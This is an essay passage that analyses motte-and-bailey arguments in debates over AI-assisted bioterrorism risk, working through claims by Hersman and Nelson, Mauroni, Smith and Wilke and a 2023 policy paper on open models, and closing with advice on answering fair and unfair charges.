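In one sentence, Hersman and Nelson make both their widest claim, that AI safety is "overly focused" on the lone wolf with a virus, and their narrowest, that it is good that companies are focusing on pandemics. They recommend adding separate tests for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people, as well as partnerships in which governments and companies pool classified intelligence and data on suspicious users. They would have little reason to recommend this if they thought the threat from AI-enabled weapons was negligible. They also suggest that somebody who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, so wider testing would help against pandemics too.

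Anyone who cites them for the broad claim is therefore reading too much into them. It is also unclear whether they establish the narrow claim. Their main evidence is that some companies publish tests on pandemics without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. That shows a gap in the weapons covered, but much less about how companies divide their attention between loners and states. The article also doesn't estimate how much of the risk comes from either group.

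Mauroni does not seem to be using two specialists' narrow claim as cover for a broader one, although he complains of a "continued overreaction" in his post's title and mocks a community that loves "its own doomsaying voice" in the subtitle. He quotes three paragraphs of the article by the specialists, one of whom, Hersman, used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. These include the passages in which they call threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" and warn that lesser attacks "could still kill many". He then announces his "biggest challenge" to their article and another he has been discussing, which a writer looking for cover would be unlikely to do.

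Mauroni's post also shows why the first step requires the surrounding text. His line that "the real threat isn't an AI-generated biological organism" sets up a joke, though it looks like the broad claim when read alone. In the next sentence he says that the US military is going to build SkyNet, the murderous computer from the *Terminator* films. His broadest serious claim is that AI-assisted bioterrorism is a "remote chance".

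Mauroni's advice fits that statement. He would prefer governments to gather intelligence on possible attackers and improve laboratory security rather than try to regulate AI, and that preference depends on AI adding little for any attacker. He calls himself a sceptic "at this point in time", which limits his claim to the present, but he doesn't retreat to a narrower claim anywhere in the post. He is openly making a broad claim, or something very close to one, so the fair response is to examine his premises about each kind of attacker.

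Someone else could still create confusion by posting Mauroni's title above a link to Hersman and Nelson's article. Readers might conclude that all three writers think the danger is exaggerated. Shackel's point about shared doctrines wouldn't help a critic here, because Mauroni states where he disagrees with the other two.

### A retreat without a return

After Active Site published its trial, one commentator argued online that the trial had measured the wrong thing, "or at least, not the most important thing". On this view, people who already know some biology will benefit from a better model long before beginners do, so a company that waits for beginners to succeed will notice the danger too late. The commentator concluded that researchers should measure how much AI helps experts.

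The author worried that people would mistake "not much novice uplift" for "not much risk", although a reader skimming the paper might think it sceptical of the risk because it calls help for novices "probably the wrong frame". The author took the risk seriously enough to propose a demanding study. Experts vary so much that two groups of them are hard to compare, so each expert would do two matched tasks, one with an LLM and one without.

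A reader then objected with a simple sum. If one person in a million wants to kill millions, there are about 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. With those figures, a PhD would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed before the two groups posed equal risk. (The sum assumes that PhDs are as likely as anyone else to want an attack, which Righetti's estimates do not.)

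The author called the argument reasonable and restated the claim, shifting the emphasis from help for novices not mattering to the earlier warning that would be missed by waiting for it. This is a real retreat under challenge, from "the wrong thing" to "too late a signal", but it isn't a motte-and-bailey. The original post had already hedged its boldest phrase and made the point about timing, and a single exchange of comments doesn't show the author returning to the stronger version. Counting every such adjustment as a trick would punish people for answering objections.

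### A dispute about future models

Warnings can have the same trouble with scope, usually in the period they cover. A 2023 policy paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous, at least at first, to release as open models, which anyone can download and run. One reason it gave was that they could help with biological weapons.

A critic followed up the paper's biological citations and found that several led back to one experiment, in which students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. The experiment had no comparison group looking for the same information with a search engine, so it couldn't measure uplift. The critic concluded that the paper gave an impression of "vastly greater" evidence than it relied on.

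Defenders replied that the critic had missed the point, because the worry was about future models. They could quote a footnote stating that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. The critic answered that the paper seemed to make different claims at different times, describing dangers from models that might be far in the future but recommending policies to start soon.

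That is a charge of motte-and-bailey in all but name. The four steps give a mixed result.

The footnote is the narrowest statement, and it is a good example of saying what is not claimed. The paper advised developers to assess a model's risks and be willing to withhold it if they outweighed the benefits. That advice requires only a reasonable chance that some future model will be dangerous. A ban on the open models of 2023 would have required evidence about those models, but the paper didn't recommend one. The critic, who described the paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, was to that extent attacking a stronger recommendation than it made.

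The complaint about citations is stronger. A reader who sees a reference after the claim that AI could help non-experts will expect a comparison with what non-experts can already do, and the footnote doesn't correct that expectation. The fairest verdict is probably that the paper's scope is unclear and some of its evidence is overstated.

Other people had gone further than the paper. One defender insisted that nobody serious was claiming that existing models posed a significant danger. Another participant replied that a researcher on a related experiment had just said that the release of Llama 2, Meta's open model of that year, had harmed everyone on Earth, apparently referring to biological risks. The defender granted that this might be one serious person. The remark didn't come from the policy paper, but the defender had made a factual claim about what people were saying, and a quick search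 disproved it.

A second experiment had the same weakness, but one of its authors gave a better answer. The author accepted that, without a search-engine comparison, the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, and said the team had considered such a comparison and decided against it. The author still maintained that future models would increase the risk, which could well be right, but that claim no longer rested on the experiment.

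Secrecy made the argument harder to settle. One biosecurity researcher said people in the field had reasons they considered too dangerous to publish. The critic replied that anyone who wants new laws based on secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they make public. Both points seem right, but a specialist who can't publish the evidence can still say which attackers, models and years the claim covers.

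The critic also suggested that a funder shared by several of the researchers might have paid for a conclusion it already wanted. Missing comparison groups are evidence of weak experiments but very little evidence of anyone's motives, and the suggestion gave defenders something easier to dispute than the citations.

Sceptics can take a warning from the same exchange. One supporter of open models thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually be a losing argument because AI was becoming more useful for nearly everything.

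### Smith's teenager

In *Here's how we're all going to die*, Smith (2026) tells a story set in 2029. An angry 16-year-old who has been romantically rejected gets hold of an LLM without safeguards and tells it to create viruses that will destroy humanity. The software and a distant laboratory do the skilled work, and civilisation collapses. Smith, an economist by training, says he has yet to hear "an even halfway-convincing argument" that this is far-fetched.

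The title is the broadest claim, and the essay doesn't support it. In the story, about a tenth of humanity survives. Smith estimates a 10% chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation and a 30% chance that it causes "truly world-changing levels of destruction", without a date for either. The title is presumably partly a joke, but someone who sees only the title won't learn that Smith thinks civilisation will probably survive.

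The estimate and the story also cover different attackers. The 10% is for bioterrorism of every kind, including by trained people and organised groups, so the chance that an unskilled teenager does it must be lower, perhaps much lower. Smith says that if civilisation ends, the cause will probably be something "at least passingly similar" to his story. It's unclear whether an attack by a dozen virologists with their own laboratory would count as similar.

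His recommendation, that people pay far more attention to AI bioterrorism, doesn't need the teenager at all. A 10% chance of losing civilisation to any terrorist would be reason enough. City Zero (2026), a Substack user replying to Smith, finds the teenager "rather implausible" but takes seriously the prospect of terrorist organisations with laboratories. A reader can thus reject the story and keep most of the recommendation. (Smith's complaint that the subject gets very little attention can also be true alongside the narrow claim, because he is talking about commentators and AI safety leaders generally, and the narrow claim can be about how companies divide their testing.)

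If Smith had answered objections to the teenager story by saying that he only meant terrorists in general, then gone back to presenting the story as a forecast, a critic would have a good case. His December follow-up, *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), doesn't do that. Smith and Naam still call the subject the most pressing issue facing the species. They acknowledge that a number of biologists disagree, but take little comfort from this because experts keep underestimating AI. In their best example, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in October 2026 that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it within weeks.

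They concede that biology isn't mathematics, which matters because a proof needs no laboratory. They also cite an OpenAI paper from November in which GPT-6 models designed proteins without specialised tools, and laboratory tests confirmed some of that ability. This is good evidence that LLMs are taking over work that once needed a biological design tool, but it doesn't show whether a teenager could get anything dangerous made.

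The scope did shift in two ways. The August story had a date, 2029, while the December argument concerns whatever AI can do by the time society has strong defences in place, which could be almost any year. The only example given of a person willing to use such a weapon is a US-educated scientist now in prison, who is very different from an untrained 16-year-old. A critic can point out that Smith's claim is openly broad, with an unclear actor and no fixed deadline, without accusing him of a trick.

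Smith and Naam also quote Esvelt, who asks his colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". This request is narrower than it may seem beside Smith's story, because a biologist could readily agree to it and still find the teenager in that story absurd.

The biologist Claus Wilke had already answered Smith. According to the extracts in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Wilke allows that somebody may one day cause some harm with an AI-designed agent, but is "quite confident" that an attack killing millions isn't a worry for at least a few decades. This claim is openly broad and specifies a scale and a period, so a critic knows what would refute it. It is also less reassuring than it sounds. Wilke doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID did, but COVID killed many millions.

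Wilke also turns to motives, suggesting that fear of superviruses is a good way to sell newsletters. That may be true, but selling newsletters doesn't show that someone is insincere.

### Answering a fair charge

An author who receives the charge should run the four steps on their own text before replying. If the critic is right, the author has two honest options. One is to defend the broad claim openly, with evidence about trained people, groups and states. The other is to withdraw it, along with any advice that depended on it. The author of the invented essay "The AI bioweapon scare is over", which in this version also advised closing a government biosecurity office, could write:

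> You're right. My title covered every attacker, but my evidence covered only beginners using 2025 models. I have changed the title and deleted "AI does not help bioterrorists". Closing the biosecurity office would only make sense if the other threats were small too, and I haven't shown that, so I withdraw the suggestion. I still think companies run too many of their tests on beginners.

The worst reply is to say "I only ever meant lone wolves" and leave the old title in place. The reply may be true, but the title will still give the next reader the same false impression, and someone using the tactic would say the same thing.

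The correction belongs at the top of the essay and wherever the author promoted it, since few people who saw the original will read a reply in the comments. Sticking to the correction is harder months later, when the author writes about the subject again and the old title is still catchier. Reusing that title without new evidence would be the return to the bailey that the critic couldn't show before.

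### Answering an unfair charge

If the essay did state its limits, the author can quote them and say where they appear. It helps to repeat the actual position, because some people will see only the exchange:

> I don't think AI-enabled biological threats are negligible. In my second paragraph, I say that AI's help to organised groups is a serious concern and that I haven't assessed state programmes. If you quote a sentence that suggested otherwise, I'll look at it again.

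This prompts the critic to provide the evidence that the first step of the test requires. It also avoids accusing the critic of weak-manning, which would start an argument about the critic's honesty instead of what the essay claims. Sometimes the critic will produce a sentence the author had forgotten, in which case the charge was partly fair.

An author should be slower to dismiss a misreading once a third or fourth person has made it. One hostile reader may not have read past the title, but if several strangers independently reach the same wrong conclusion, something in the text is probably causing it.

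The wide statement may also come from an admirer who cites the essay as proof that AI-assisted bioweapons are no longer a worry. The author didn't write that and isn't to blame for it. But if the author shares the admirer's post with thanks, a critic has some reason to treat the two as holding one doctrine. The author can easily post a short public reply, such as "Thanks, but I only looked at beginners", though it may put off the admirer.
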